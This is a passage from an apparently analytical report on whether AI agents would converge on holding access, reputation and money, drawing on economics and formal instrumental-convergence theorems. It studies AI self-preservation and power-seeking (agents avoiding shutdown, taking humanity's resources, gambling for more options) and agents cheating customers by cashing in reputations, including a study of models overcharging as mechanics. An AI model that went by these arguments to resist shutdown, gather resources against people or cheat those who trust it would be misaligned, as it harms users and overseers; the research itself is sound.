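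Better identification alone probably wouldn't change the banks' minds. Proof, a company in Boston, has introduced x401, a system that lets a website check whom an agent represents, and Meta is developing a standard for the same purpose. But some grantors also have a financial reason to refuse. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warns that agents could drain banks' cheapest deposits by constantly moving customers' money to wherever it earns most, Cailian Press reports. US current accounts pay about 0.1% on average and some online accounts pay 3.3% to 5%, so a customer with $10,000 could gain at least $320 a year. The head of Wells Fargo called this worry completely exaggerated because customers can already switch online themselves. If Sløk is right, though, a bank would lose money by admitting even an honest agent.

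Firms refuse agents access partly because some agents have entered systems without permission. Unauthorized access is a security problem, though, and an agent cannot openly hold or trade it.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

An agent also depends on permissions that its principal does not control. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff, so the company disabled both models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

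Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely that week. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the company said the order did not specify the security concerns behind it, and objected that the process was neither transparent nor based on technical facts. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the ban to worries about cybersecurity.

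For almost three weeks, no ordinary customer could use either model at any price. An agent with $10,000 in the bank was better off than one with only a contract for Fable 5, because it could pay for a different model.

Access to two suppliers would also have helped. If each has a 5% chance of being unavailable next month, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. The risks would not be independent if one government could restrict both suppliers with the same order.

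### Narrow permissions and gatekeeping positions

Ribot and Peluso distinguish controlling access, which means deciding whether others get it, from maintaining access, which means using resources or influence to keep it open. A worker, for example, maintains access to a job by giving an employer labour and part of what it produces. The reef agent maintains a narrow permission by paying for its sonar licence. An agent that decides who gets the licences holds a gatekeeping position.

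A gatekeeping position can be useful to almost any agent because others will offer something in return for access, whereas a narrow permission is useful only to agents that need the specific thing it allows. Suppose an agent assigns a retailer's 50 delivery jobs each week and may openly charge $20 for each assignment. The position would earn the theorem prover $1,000 a week, the same as it would earn the furniture seller, even though the theorem prover has nothing to deliver.

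Most appointed gatekeepers are not allowed to do this. A marketplace charges sellers openly because it owns the gate, but an employee who charged suppliers for contracts would be taking bribes. If the retailer forbids its agent to accept anything in return for the jobs, the position is useful only for what the agent can do with it directly, and the theorem prover would have no reason to seek it. Agents would therefore plausibly converge on gatekeeping only to the extent that gatekeepers can exchange their decisions for other things.

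Access can give an agent bargaining power even if the agent doesn't control anyone else's access. Rajan and Zingales (1998), in *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, argue that a firm can give people power by letting them work with a critical resource, such as a machine or an idea, without letting them own it. This can motivate them better than ownership, because they gain power only if they make the right investment in the resource. If the furniture seller spends two years learning how the retailer's suppliers behave, it becomes harder for the retailer to replace. But that knowledge is worth much less to any other firm, so it doesn't make the agent better able to leave.

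### Would agents converge on access?

Access arguably comes first because an AI agent can't hold anything else without it. The agent reaches its money through someone else's account, and the money is useless if it isn't allowed to spend it. It also runs on chips that someone lets it use. An agent that understood this would secure its permissions before it saved anything.

But an agent that needs some access won't always want more. Suppose a quarter of the sellers that the furniture seller might need next month refuse to deal with AI agents, and it can't replace them. Its $10,000 is then worth about $7,500 to it. If it could cut refusals to 5% by spending $1,000 on identity checks, its remaining $9,000 would be worth $8,550, so it should buy the checks. Spending another $1,000 to eliminate the remaining refusals would leave it with only $8,000. Once it has the first few essential permissions,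 it should go back to keeping money.

Permissions also differ more between goals than the other resources do. The theorem prover needs access to a library of formal proofs, the furniture seller needs a place on a marketplace, and the reef agent needs sonar images and a boat booking. None of them would swap its permission for another's, so saying that all three seek access is correct but not very informative.

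Goal-directed agents share a few broad permissions, including the use of a payment account, a model to run on and the continued approval of their principals. Approval is probably the most widely shared, since an agent that loses it may immediately lose everything else. These permissions are useful for almost any goal because they are versatile or essential, not because an agent could exchange them.

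### Keynes's four terms for access

Keynes's sum fits access less well than it fits money or compute.

| Term | Narrow permission | Gatekeeping position |
|---|---|---|
| Yield from use (q) | High for some goals and zero for most | Direct use, plus any fees or favours the holder may accept |
| Carrying cost (c) | Fees, identity checks and following the grantor's rules | The same, plus the work of making decisions |
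| Liquidity premium (l) | About zero unless the grantor allows transfers | About zero, because the holder can't usually sell the position |
| Expected price change (a) | No gain the holder can collect | No gain the holder can collect |

The sum is hard to apply to access because it measures a return on an asset's price, and access often has no price. The furniture seller's place on the marketplace yields $1,000 a month and is worth $20,000, but the seller has a 5% chance of losing it each month, so the expected loss is also $1,000 a month. If we count that loss as a carrying cost, the total return is zero. This is right for an agent that paid $20,000 for the place, but an agent that got it for free is $20,000 better off.

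The terms also can't be added up separately for each resource. If the furniture seller has $10,000 but no permission to spend it, getting the permission is worth $10,000. Getting the money is worth the same if it already has the permission. Having both is worth only $10,000, so adding the two values would count the same spending twice.

Finally, the risk of losing access depends on what the holder does. A marketplace is more likely to remove a seller that cheats its customers, whereas wheat spoils at the same rate whether or not its owner is honest. If one dishonest sale raised the monthly chance of removal from 5% to 10%, the seller's place would be worth $10,000 instead of $20,000. Even a seller that doesn't care about its customers should therefore cheat only if it would gain more than $10,000 from that sale.

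## Reputation: a record that stays with its holder

If a marketplace removes the furniture seller for cheating, the seller loses only its sales there, but bad reviews can reduce its sales anywhere buyers can read them.

An agent with a good reputation can attract more customers, charge more, and get suppliers to deliver before it pays them. Deferred payment is a form of credit, so the agent can manage with less cash.

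A rating of 4.9 from 2,000 customers is worth more than the same rating from three. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) therefore treats reputation as two quantities, a score and the depth of the record behind it. In its model, the same improvement in score brings in more business when the record is deeper.

### What a good record is worth

Established sellers often get higher prices than new ones, but they may also have better goods or write better descriptions. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) separated these effects by having one person sell from both an established account and new ones. Their co-author John Swanson, a postcard dealer, had an eBay account with a score above 2,000 and only one negative review. He opened seven new accounts and assembled 200 pairs of similar lots of old postcards. A random draw decided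 which lot in each pair he would sell from the established account.

Buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more to the established account, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot, though the plausible range runs from just below zero to about 18%. The established account sold 63% of its lots, while the new accounts sold 56%. Some of the difference may have come from buyers' own memories, since 23 of the established account's 137 bidders had left it feedback before the experiment. If the furniture seller could charge 8.1% more on $10,000 of monthly orders, its record would be worth $810 a month.

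The researchers then gave three of the new accounts one or two negative reviews each. These accounts sold 14 of 35 lots, and similar accounts without negative reviews sold 16, a difference too small to mean much. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the total score and never opened the reviews, which may explain why the negative ones had little effect.

There is less evidence from markets where AI agents trade. In *Diagon* (2026), agents posted jobs for one another and paid for the results. Agents with better payment histories tended to finish richer, and the same pairs traded repeatedly far more often than expected by chance. Wealth could partly explain the better payment histories, because an agent with plenty of money can more easily pay in full.

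*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied language models in the position of a car mechanic, who knows better than the customer what needs fixing. When customers could see the models' reputations, the models less often did too little work or charged for work they had not done. But models given the goal of increasing the total gain to everyone did more unnecessary work. An unnecessary repair still leaves the customer with a working car, which may be why reputation did not discourage it.

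### Records in place of money

Narayana Kocherlakota proved in *Money is Memory* (1996; journal version 1998) that a sufficiently good record could replace money. He compared two ways of supporting trade in economies where nobody can bind themselves to a promise. One is money, an object in fixed supply that nobody wants for its own sake. The other is "memory", which means that traders know the full history of everyone they have dealt with, directly or indirectly. Any outcome possible with money is also possible with memory, and memory sometimes allows outcomes that money does not.

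Dentler's lecture notes *Money Is Memory* (2026) illustrate this with three kinds of trader, who make wine, paper and cigarettes. The same example works with our three kinds of agent. Theorem provers still want desks, furniture sellers want photographs and reef agents want chip time, but now there are many of each and they meet in random pairs. Supplying a good lowers an agent's payoff by 0.2, and getting the good it wants raises it by 1.

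No two of these agents can barter. Suppose half of them start with a token, and none can hold more than one. A reef agent with a token buys chip time from a theorem prover without one. The theorem prover later uses the token to buy desks from a furniture seller, who can then use it to buy photographs.

A public record that marks half the traders as "in credit" can replace the tokens. When a reef agent in credit meets a theorem prover that is not, the theorem prover supplies the chip time and the mark passes to it. It agrees because the mark will get it desks later. Every trade that was possible with tokens is still possible.

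A full record also allows trades that tokens do not. A sale for tokens requires a buyer who has one and a seller who doesn't, which is true in only a quarter of the meetings where one trader wants the other's good. With a full record, traders can use the arrangement that Rupert and colleagues described, in which everyone supplies anyone who wants their good as long as everybody has always done so. This allows four times as many trades. A full record also requires less patience. Trading with tokens works only if traders value a gain next period at 60% or more of the same gain now, but trading with a full record works at about 43%.

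AI agents could keep such records easily, since a blockchain is already a public history of transactions. Within a group that trusted the same record, they would probably need less money. The reef agent could take chip time today and supply photographs to somebody else next week, without holding money in between. It would still need dollars to pay the boat's crew, who don't use the record. People may also prefer money even when they could do without it. Duffy and Puzzello found that players kept using tokens instead of making gifts.

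The mark in the first arrangement is practically money, because the holder loses it by using it. An ordinary reputation stays with its holder, so the furniture seller still has the good reviews after they bring in a customer.

Several things can stop a record from replacing money. For example, if the theorem prover supplies chip time privately, nobody else knows that it deserves desks, but a token would be enough to prove it. Dentler concludes that an economy needs money only if traders can't commit to future actions and their records are imperfect.

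A record may also leave out what an agent could have done. *Money versus memory* finds that knowing a trader's own very recent past can be enough to replace money, but this result changes if the record omits trading opportunities. If a furniture seller supplied no desks last week, others need to know whether it refused a buyer or nobody asked.

Mistakes are another problem, because if everyone stops cooperating after a single refusal, one software fault could end all trade in a market with thousands of agents. Punishing only the agent that refused is safer, but it requires knowing which agent that was and recognising it next time.

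### Selling a name

Firms do sell their reputations, usually along with the business. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models a firm whose only asset is its name. If customers can't see that the firm has changed hands, they keep trusting the name, so a newcomer will pay for it. However, some buyers will be bad firms, which may have more to gain from buying a good name because, unlike competent newcomers, they can't build one themselves.

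A name can also keep its value when customers do notice the sale. *Observable Reputation Trading* (Hakenes and Peitz, 2006) uses the example of German doctors, who sell their practices when they retire. Suppose a practice has privately insured patients who bring in an extra €50,000 a year. A good new doctor who would need three years to find such patients alone might pay up to €150,000 for them. A bad one would lose them after a year and should pay no more than €50,000. Good doctors therefore outbid bad ones, which gives patients a reason to stay. A German guide for doctors estimates that 30% of privately insured patients leave anyway.

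An AI agent's owner may be able to sell its record much more easily. In ERC-8004, a public standard for registering agents on blockchains, each agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a transfer clears the address where the agent receives payments, so that customers don't keep paying the old owner. The agent's reviews are attached to its identity, so the buyer gets them too.

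Customers can see this kind of sale on the public ledger. But they may not notice if the owner replaces the agent's model or rewrites its prompt, and either could affect its behavior more than a sale would. If the furniture-selling agent switched to a different model, its old reviews would still be good evidence about the retailer's desks, but weak evidence about how the agent would handle a complaint.

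It may even be unclear which agent a record describes. Arbel and colleagues point out that AI agents can copy themselves, split and merge. They separate "thin" identity, which links an AI's actions to a responsible person, from "thick" identity, which distinguishes agents with different goals. If seventeen copies of the furniture seller share one record and one of them cheats, customers may have reason to distrust all seventeen because they run on the same model. The companies that Arbel and colleagues propose could hold a record longer than any one agent could, much as a law firm can keep its reputation after its partners leave.

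### Keeping a reputation or cashing it in

An agent that can't sell its reputation can still turn it into money by cheating the customers who trust it. In Gatta and colleagues' model, an agent chooses in each period whether to serve its customers honestly or steal from them. If it is honest, it earns a fee on the business it handles, and good service improves its reputation. If it steals, it gets a much larger sum once, then must continue under a damaged reputation or a new name.

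Suppose the furniture seller handles $10,000 of customers' orders a month. In the paper's main example, the fee is 6% and a thief can take 70%, so the seller can earn $600 a month or steal $7,000 once. Starting again under a new name costs $500, and that name attracts only 1% as much business. The table ignores the cost of good service and, except where noted, assumes that reputations change very slowly.

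| Case | Stay honest | Steal once |
|---|---|---|
| A gain next month is worth 90% of the same gain now | $6,000 | $6,550 |
| A gain next month is worth 95% | $12,000 | $6,610 |
| 95%, and a new name recovers all the business after a year without sales | $12,000 | $12,660 |
| 95%, and the seller keeps its old name and half its business | $12,000 | $12,700 |
| 90%, with a $2,000 deposit that the seller loses if it steals | $5,200 | $4,550 |

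The first two rows show how much patience matters. The seller should keep its reputation if it values a gain next month at more than about 91% of the same gain now. If this were the shop's last month, honesty would earn the seller only $600. Similarly, an agent that expects its principal to shut it down soon should care less about the future, so it has less reason to be honest.

Being able to sell the name would give its holder a reason to stay honest in the last month. If a buyer would pay $8,000 for the name with a clean record, honesty that month would bring in $8,600, more than the $7,000 from stealing. Hakenes and Peitz mention other models in which selling reputations also reduces the temptation to cheat.

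One might expect a better reputation always to make an agent more honest, because it has more to lose. But customers also trust it with more money. Each extra $1,000 of monthly orders adds $700 to what the furniture seller could steal. At 90%, it adds only $600 to the value of staying honest, so the temptation grows with the reputation. At 95%, it adds $1,200 and the temptation shrinks. In general, if θ is the share that the agent can steal, f is the fee and β is the value of next period's gains relative to the same gains now, a better reputation increases the temptation when

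θ > f / (1 − β).

This condition is exact only when reputations barely change from one period to the next. When they change faster, the temptation can rise in some situations and fall in others.

The third row shows the danger of letting agents start again easily under new names. If the seller could recover all its business within a year, it would do better to steal, but if recovery took two years, stealing would be worth only about $9,800. An agent that can keep its old name may also be tempted to steal, since one theft barely affects a record with thousands of good reviews. In simulations by Gatta and colleagues, cheating was generally worthwhile in fewer situations when cheats had to start again under a new name than when they could keep the old one.

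A deposit can make up for a weak reputation, as in the last row. It costs the seller $80 a month, because stock earns 4% a month more than cash. In the model, agents with larger deposits also put less effort into good service. Agents without a trusted record may need to hold more money for deposits, even if they can't spend it.

### Newcomers pay for other people's new names

When names are easy to replace, honest newcomers bear some of the resulting harm. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999; final version 2001), Friedman and Resnick study a market where traders meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1. A trader who exploits a cooperative partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. With permanent names, almost everyone cooperates if traders punish anyone who cheated in the previous round.

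If traders can change names at will, a cheat can come back the next day as a newcomer. Established traders can discourage this by making newcomers "pay their dues", which in the model means exploiting them some of the time, so that nobody wants to give up an established name and go through it again. The discount that eBay's new sellers had to accept may be a mild version of this.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does much better than this in a large market where people occasionally make mistakes. If a share α of traders leaves each period and new ones replace them, the highest average gain per period is about

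1 − α / (2 − α),

compared with almost 1 if names are permanent. If 10% leave each period, the average gain is about 0.95, but if 25% leave, it is only 0.86. Many AI agents exist only for one short task, so a market of such agents could have very high turnover and lose more than eBay does.

Entry fees can also discourage people from taking new names, but a fee large enough to stop a rich cheat may keep out an honest trader with little money. Friedman and Resnick prefer a trusted intermediary that gives each person only one pseudonym per market. Encryption can prevent even the intermediary from knowing which pseudonym belongs to whom. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to the people or firms behind them, because a developer can create a thousand agents in an afternoon.

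### Registries for AI agents

The ERC-8004 registries opened on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. One registry gives each agent an identity, another collects feedback from its clients, and a third is for independent checks of its work. By 13 May, more than 170,000 agents had registered on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain.

Few of them seem to be working agents. Xiong and colleagues found that only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one service that was online. The registry for independent checks was not yet running on any of the three chains. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left that registry out because it held so little data.

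Most of the feedback is also unreliable. Reviewers rarely provide evidence that they used the agent, and they don't all measure the same thing, so nobody can meaningfully average their scores. An agent's owner can't review it from the same account but can easily open others. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

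| Blockchain | Reviewers who appeared to be coordinated fakes | Rated agents left with no reviews after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% |

A buyer that relied on these scores could lose a lot of money. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a score doesn't limit how much the buyer risks. It describes a network in which agents decide how much to trust one another, and a group of fake agents can't gain more trust from honest agents by adding members. Another standard, ERC-8183, reduces the need for trust by holding a client's payment until an evaluator approves the work, though the client must then trust the evaluator.

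AI agents already have cheap shared records, but these lack the reliability that Kocherlakota's result requires. The registries also can't yet show how much agents value a reputation, because so many agents are inactive and so many reviews are fake.

### Keynes's four terms for reputation

| Term | Record tied to one agent | Name that the owner can sell |
|---|---|---|
| Yield from use (q) | High if the agent depends on others' trust | The same, if customers stay after a sale |
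| Carrying cost (c) | Good service, plus the risk of sudden loss | The same |
| Liquidity premium (l) | About zero, though it can help the agent borrow | Low, because few buyers can use the name |
| Expected price change (a) | No gain the holder can collect | Up after successes and down after failures |

The last entry comes from Tadelis (2001), in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, where the price of a name follows the firm's results.

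Agents with different goals would all benefit from a record of paying their debts, because almost any supplier or lender cares about that. Other parts of a reputation are useful for far fewer goals. The theorem prover's record of correct proofs would not help it sell a sofa, and the reef agent's accurate maps would not persuade a mathematician to check a lemma. Each agent would have good reason to build a different reputation, and none could spend its reputation like money to pay the boat's crew.

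Reputation is also risky to rely on in an emergency. If the furniture seller sends out a hundred faulty desks, it may have to refund customers in the same week that new orders stop and suppliers start asking for payment in advance. An agent can also lose its reputation through no fault of its own. If a serious flaw turns up in a model that thousands of agents use, customers may stop trusting all of them at once, including those with perfect records. So even an agent with an excellent reputation has a reason to keep some money.

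## What instrumental convergence predicts about resources

So far, the case for holding each of the four resources has depended on details such as who pays an agent's bills and how long it expects to keep trading. Omohundro and Bostrom expect agents to gather resources almost regardless of such details. Several researchers have since stated this prediction mathematically, which makes it easier to see its assumptions and which resources it covers.

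### A world without trade

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a world divided into regions. At each step, an agent chooses an action for every region. Some actions require resources and some produce them. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total score.

How such an agent would act in a region it doesn't care about depends on whether the region offers what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a plan that yields more resources than it uses. For example, solar panels take energy to make but later collect more than that.

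Suppose the agent could carry out a cheap lunch in some region using only resources that its best plan leaves idle. Doing so can't lower its score, so at least one of its best plans includes gathering resources in that region. If the extra resources also let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them, all of its best plans include gathering resources in that region.

An agent that cares a little about what happens in the region may still take its resources. Suppose the agent can score 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 130 with them. If nothing that happens in the region could change its score by more than 20, it will take the resources. If events there could change its score by as much as 40, the theorem no longer guarantees that it will.

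Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. If there is a region of ten bits that it doesn't care about and ten 0s elsewhere, it burns all ten bits and uses the energy to change the 0s. If it does care about the region, it still changes it, by turning nearly every bit there into a 1 or burning it.

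But the agent has a use for the energy only while there are 0s left to change. If there were only three 0s elsewhere, it would need to burn only three bits and would gain nothing from burning the other seven. So an agent whose goal can be fully achieved may have no reason to keep gathering resources.

The score in this model depends only on the final state of the world, so an agent loses nothing by spending a long time gathering resources. The model also has no other agents competing for them, although Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss trade separately. They expect a powerful agent to trade with people only while trading gains it more than taking what they have would. They think Earth's resources would be worth taking, since each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, or nearly 3 kilowatt-hours.

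In the model, a resource is anything that makes more actions possible, including technology. The theorems therefore predict that the agent will gather whatever its plan requires, but they don't predict which resources would be common to agents with different plans.

### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019; conference version 2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask more generally what an agent would do under most possible goals. In their model, an agent moves between a fixed number of places and gets a reward in each place it visits. A goal is a list of how much reward each place gives.

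They define the power of a position s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average, over possible goals, of V(s) − R(s).

Here V(s) is the highest total reward the agent could get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward it gets for being there. A reward one step later is worth γ times the same reward now. The fraction at the front stops power from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. A position is powerful if an agent could do well from there under many different goals.

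The paper's main example is a small map with three exits from the starting point. The table gives the agent's power after each move, assuming each place's reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| First move | What the agent can do afterwards | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Stay in one place forever | 0.50 |
| Go left | Move between two places, but remain in only one of them | 0.59 |
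| Go right | Move between two places and remain in either | 0.67 |

An agent that shuts down gets what that one place offers, which averages one-half, while an agent that goes right can settle in the better of two places, which averages two-thirds.

The ranking doesn't depend on these particular random numbers. The right-hand room contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the left-hand one. If we take any goal that makes going left best and swap the rewards between matching places in the two rooms, going right is then at least as good as going left. So if we shuffle the rewards in every possible way, at least as many goals favour right as left.

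In a simpler case, shutting down leads an agent to one final state, while staying on lets it choose among nine others. If the agent cares only about which state it ends up in, and is equally likely to prefer any of the ten, it has a 90% chance of staying on.

These results apply to agents that plan perfectly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends them to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing the decision-maker's settings can redirect it towards different outcomes.

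None of these theorems is about money or compute specifically. Turner and colleagues use money as an everyday example of power, and they conjecture, but don't prove, that agents who care about the distant future almost as much as the present will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. To apply the theorems' results about options to a particular resource, one has to show that holding it leaves more options open than spending it would.

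### Option sets and random goals

Tarsney makes this connection more directly, with fewer assumptions about goals and the world. An agent faces a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each strategy the agent could follow gives every outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls this list of probabilities a lottery. The agent's option set contains every lottery it could bring about from its present position.

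Suppose exactly one of three things will happen: somebody finishes a proof, somebody finishes a map of a reef, or somebody sells a warehouse full of sofas. With $10,000, an agent can give any outcome it chooses a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. With $20,000, it can raise its chosen outcome to 70%, with the other two at 15% each.

We don't know what the agent wants, so Tarsney treats its goal as randomly generated. Under this assumption, no outcome is more likely than another to be the one the agent values, no pattern of values is ruled out in advance, and the agent prefers some outcomes to others. Tarsney also assumes that the agent always chooses the option with the highest expected value.

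One position gives more power than another by inclusion if it offers all the same options and at least one more. According to Proposition 1, a random agent is then more likely than not to choose the larger option set. For example, suppose a new option would help a third of possible agents and make no difference to the others. The agents it helps will all choose the larger set, and the others will choose either set with equal probability, so two-thirds will choose the larger set overall.

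A stricter comparison is interiority, in which the larger set extends past the smaller one in every direction. The $20,000 set extends past the $10,000 set in this way, because an agent could use the extra money to shift any mixture of outcomes it could get with $10,000 a little towards any outcome. By Proposition 2, a random agent will then choose the larger set with probability 1.

An agent would even risk ruining its plans to get the extra money, though an agent that is easier to satisfy would accept less risk. If the agent cares only about the map, it has a 50% chance of success with $10,000 and a 70% chance with $20,000. It should try for the larger sum unless the attempt has more than about a 29% chance of ruining its plans completely. An agent that would be equally happy with the map or the proof has a 75% chance of being satisfied with $10,000 and an 85% chance with $20,000, so it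 should accept a risk of ruin of only up to about 12%.

Tarsney suggests that money, energy or compute could widen an agent's options in every direction. Proposition 2 would then support the claim that agents with almost any goal will acquire them. But Tarsney considers the connection fairly tenuous, because supposing that a resource helps with literally any goal takes quite a bit of idealisation. Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so inclusion and interiority rarely apply exactly.

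Proposition 2 shows that $20,000 is better than $10,000 if the extra money costs nothing, but it doesn't show whether $10,000 in cash is better than $10,000 of chip time. Compared with cash, the chip time might raise the highest possible chance of a proof to 60% and lower the highest possible chance of a map to 40%. Neither option set would then contain the other, so the proposition wouldn't apply.

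*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a similar warning. As with Kreps's menus, extra options can't hurt if adding them changes nothing else. But acquiring a resource takes time, can change the agent's surroundings and may provoke others to respond, and any of these can make the old options worse.

### Positions that nobody can rank

One might hope to avoid this problem by measuring the size of an option set instead of checking whether it contains another. Tarsney shows that simply having more options isn't enough. Suppose one path leads to a lottery with a 1/2 chance of outcome A, 1/3 of B and 1/6 of C. The other path offers a choice between two lotteries:

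- a 1/3 chance of A, 1/2 of B and 1/6 of C
- a 1/6 chance of A, 2/3 of B and 1/6 of C.

The second path offers more options, but a random agent is no more likely to take it. The chance of C is the same throughout, so an agent will take the first path if it prefers A to B and the second if it prefers B to A. These two preferences are equally likely.

Proposition 5 goes further and rules out any complete ranking of positions by power that would predict what random agents choose. For four possible outcomes, Tarsney's proof compares two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can give any one outcome a 50% chance, leaving a 1/6 chance for each of the others. The table shows the chance of a satisfactory result for two kinds of agent.

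| Position | Agent that would accept any outcome but one | Agent that would accept only one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Can rule out one outcome | 100% | 33% |
| Can give one outcome a 50% chance | 83% | 50% |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants the best chance of the one good outcome. Which position a random agent prefers therefore depends on how common each kind is, and we don't know this if we know only that the agent's goal is random.

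Similarly, an agent that mainly needs to avoid disaster might keep a reserve from the $10,000 for emergencies, while one that needs a breakthrough might spend it all on its best chance of getting one. Both would be using their resources to get more power, in some sense, but they would hold different things.

The positive results are more useful for predicting an agent's behavior when it could become powerful enough to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Having that much power is at least as good as any other position for every goal, so most agents would want it unless the attempt was too risky or they could already expect to do very well. Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many competing agents, where even the strongest are far from absolute power and pursuing more usually requires sacrifices. Instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in that world, which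 is clearly the kind the three agents with $10,000 each are in.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have without being worth the trouble of getting. Being a billionaire would help most people with their plans, but most people don't try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by gathering resources first.

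One reply is that a superintelligence could gather resources so easily that it would give up almost nothing. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This seems right about drawbacks such as boredom or lost leisure, but less so about energy, because whether a solar panel returns more energy than it took to build doesn't depend on anyone's desires.

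Gallow then works out what an agent would do if its desires were random. In a single choice between two actions, each action is equally likely to be better for the agent, even if one of them would bring in a fortune. But Gallow finds some biases when there are more than two actions or several successive choices.

One bias is towards actions with predictable results. A predictable action tends to suit a random agent either very well or very badly, while the value of an unpredictable one is an average over many possible results. The predictable action is therefore more often the best available, and also more often the worst. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's example with three actions, the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

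The agent also tends to keep its present desires and to prefer choices that lead to more choices later. Suppose the agent is offered a new prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent will refuse the first prize 90% of the time. Turner and colleagues proved a similar result about keeping options open.

However, Gallow finds no general bias towards gaining resources, which is different from a bias towards having more choices later. In one example, the agent can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing can lead to many more choices, so under some further assumptions a random agent is much more likely to play. By the same logic, an agent could gamble away its $10,000 if winning would lead to enough further decisions.

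Much of the disagreement between Gallow and Tarsney is about what counts as the same outcome. Gallow assumes that we can't infer how much an agent wants one possible world from how much it wants any other, even when one has a finished map and $1,000 left over and the other has the same map and no money. In Tarsney's examples, the agent can reach the same outcome by different routes, so having more ways to reach it is an advantage.

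Real agents are probably somewhere in between. The reef agent would want its map in both worlds, but it might also have preferences about how it gets there. Suppose gathering a resource is worth 2 to an agent because it helps with its main goal, and the agent also likes or dislikes the act of gathering by a random amount between −10 and 10. It will gather the resource 60% of the time, or 90% if the resource is worth 8. Tarsney makes the related point that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. So preferences about actions can weaken convergence without eliminating it.

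### From useful to catastrophic

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that people often conflate. Goal Realization is the claim that some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would pursue them to the point where success would permanently disempower humanity.

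Money illustrates the gaps between these claims. It helps with nearly anyone's goals, and most people pursue some of it. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month but wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of being caught, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. So one can be confident that agents would find money useful and still doubt that they would take it by any means.

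Thorstad has three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorems to support the catastrophic claim. One is that the theorems are about agents avoiding shutdown, and extending them to accumulating resources is only a conjecture. Another is that an agent could seek power in Turner and colleagues' sense in order to save whales or benefit humanity, so the theorems don't show that its power would be bad for people.

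Thorstad's Dreamland example replaces the single place for shutdown with a large network of places where the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If staying on leads to nine places and Dreamland has 100, the earlier counting argument implies that about 92% of random agents will enter Dreamland. Nobody expects a sophisticated agent to choose Dreamland just because it has more places. But if the agent would treat 100 ways of counting sheep as roughly the same outcome, we can't learn much by counting the places it could reach.

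This is a strong objection to counting options, but it doesn't affect Tarsney's Proposition 2. Someone with $20,000 is better off because they have a better chance of getting what they want, whatever that is, and not because of the number of outcomes on a list.

Finally, Thorstad argues that shuffling an agent's values reveals little about what the agent will do. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two values were swapped. But upbringing and learning made the swapped values very unlikely, so it isn't just luck that this person is not a robber. Developers likewise don't pick an agent's goals at random. If training reliably teaches agents not to take what belongs to others, knowing that most conceivable goals would favour taking it doesn't help much in predicting what those agents will do.

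How reliably training does this is an empirical question. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, GPT-4o replied that it would refuse to infect everyone with tumours. That suggests the model understands the moral problem, but a refusal in conversation is fairly weak evidence of how an agent would behave during a long task with real resources.

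### Whether current models gather more than they need

Most experiments on power-seeking don't measure how many resources agents gather. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that researchers often look instead at whether a model escapes human control or wins by illegitimate means. A model could do either without wanting more money or compute, and it could accumulate those resources without breaking any rules.

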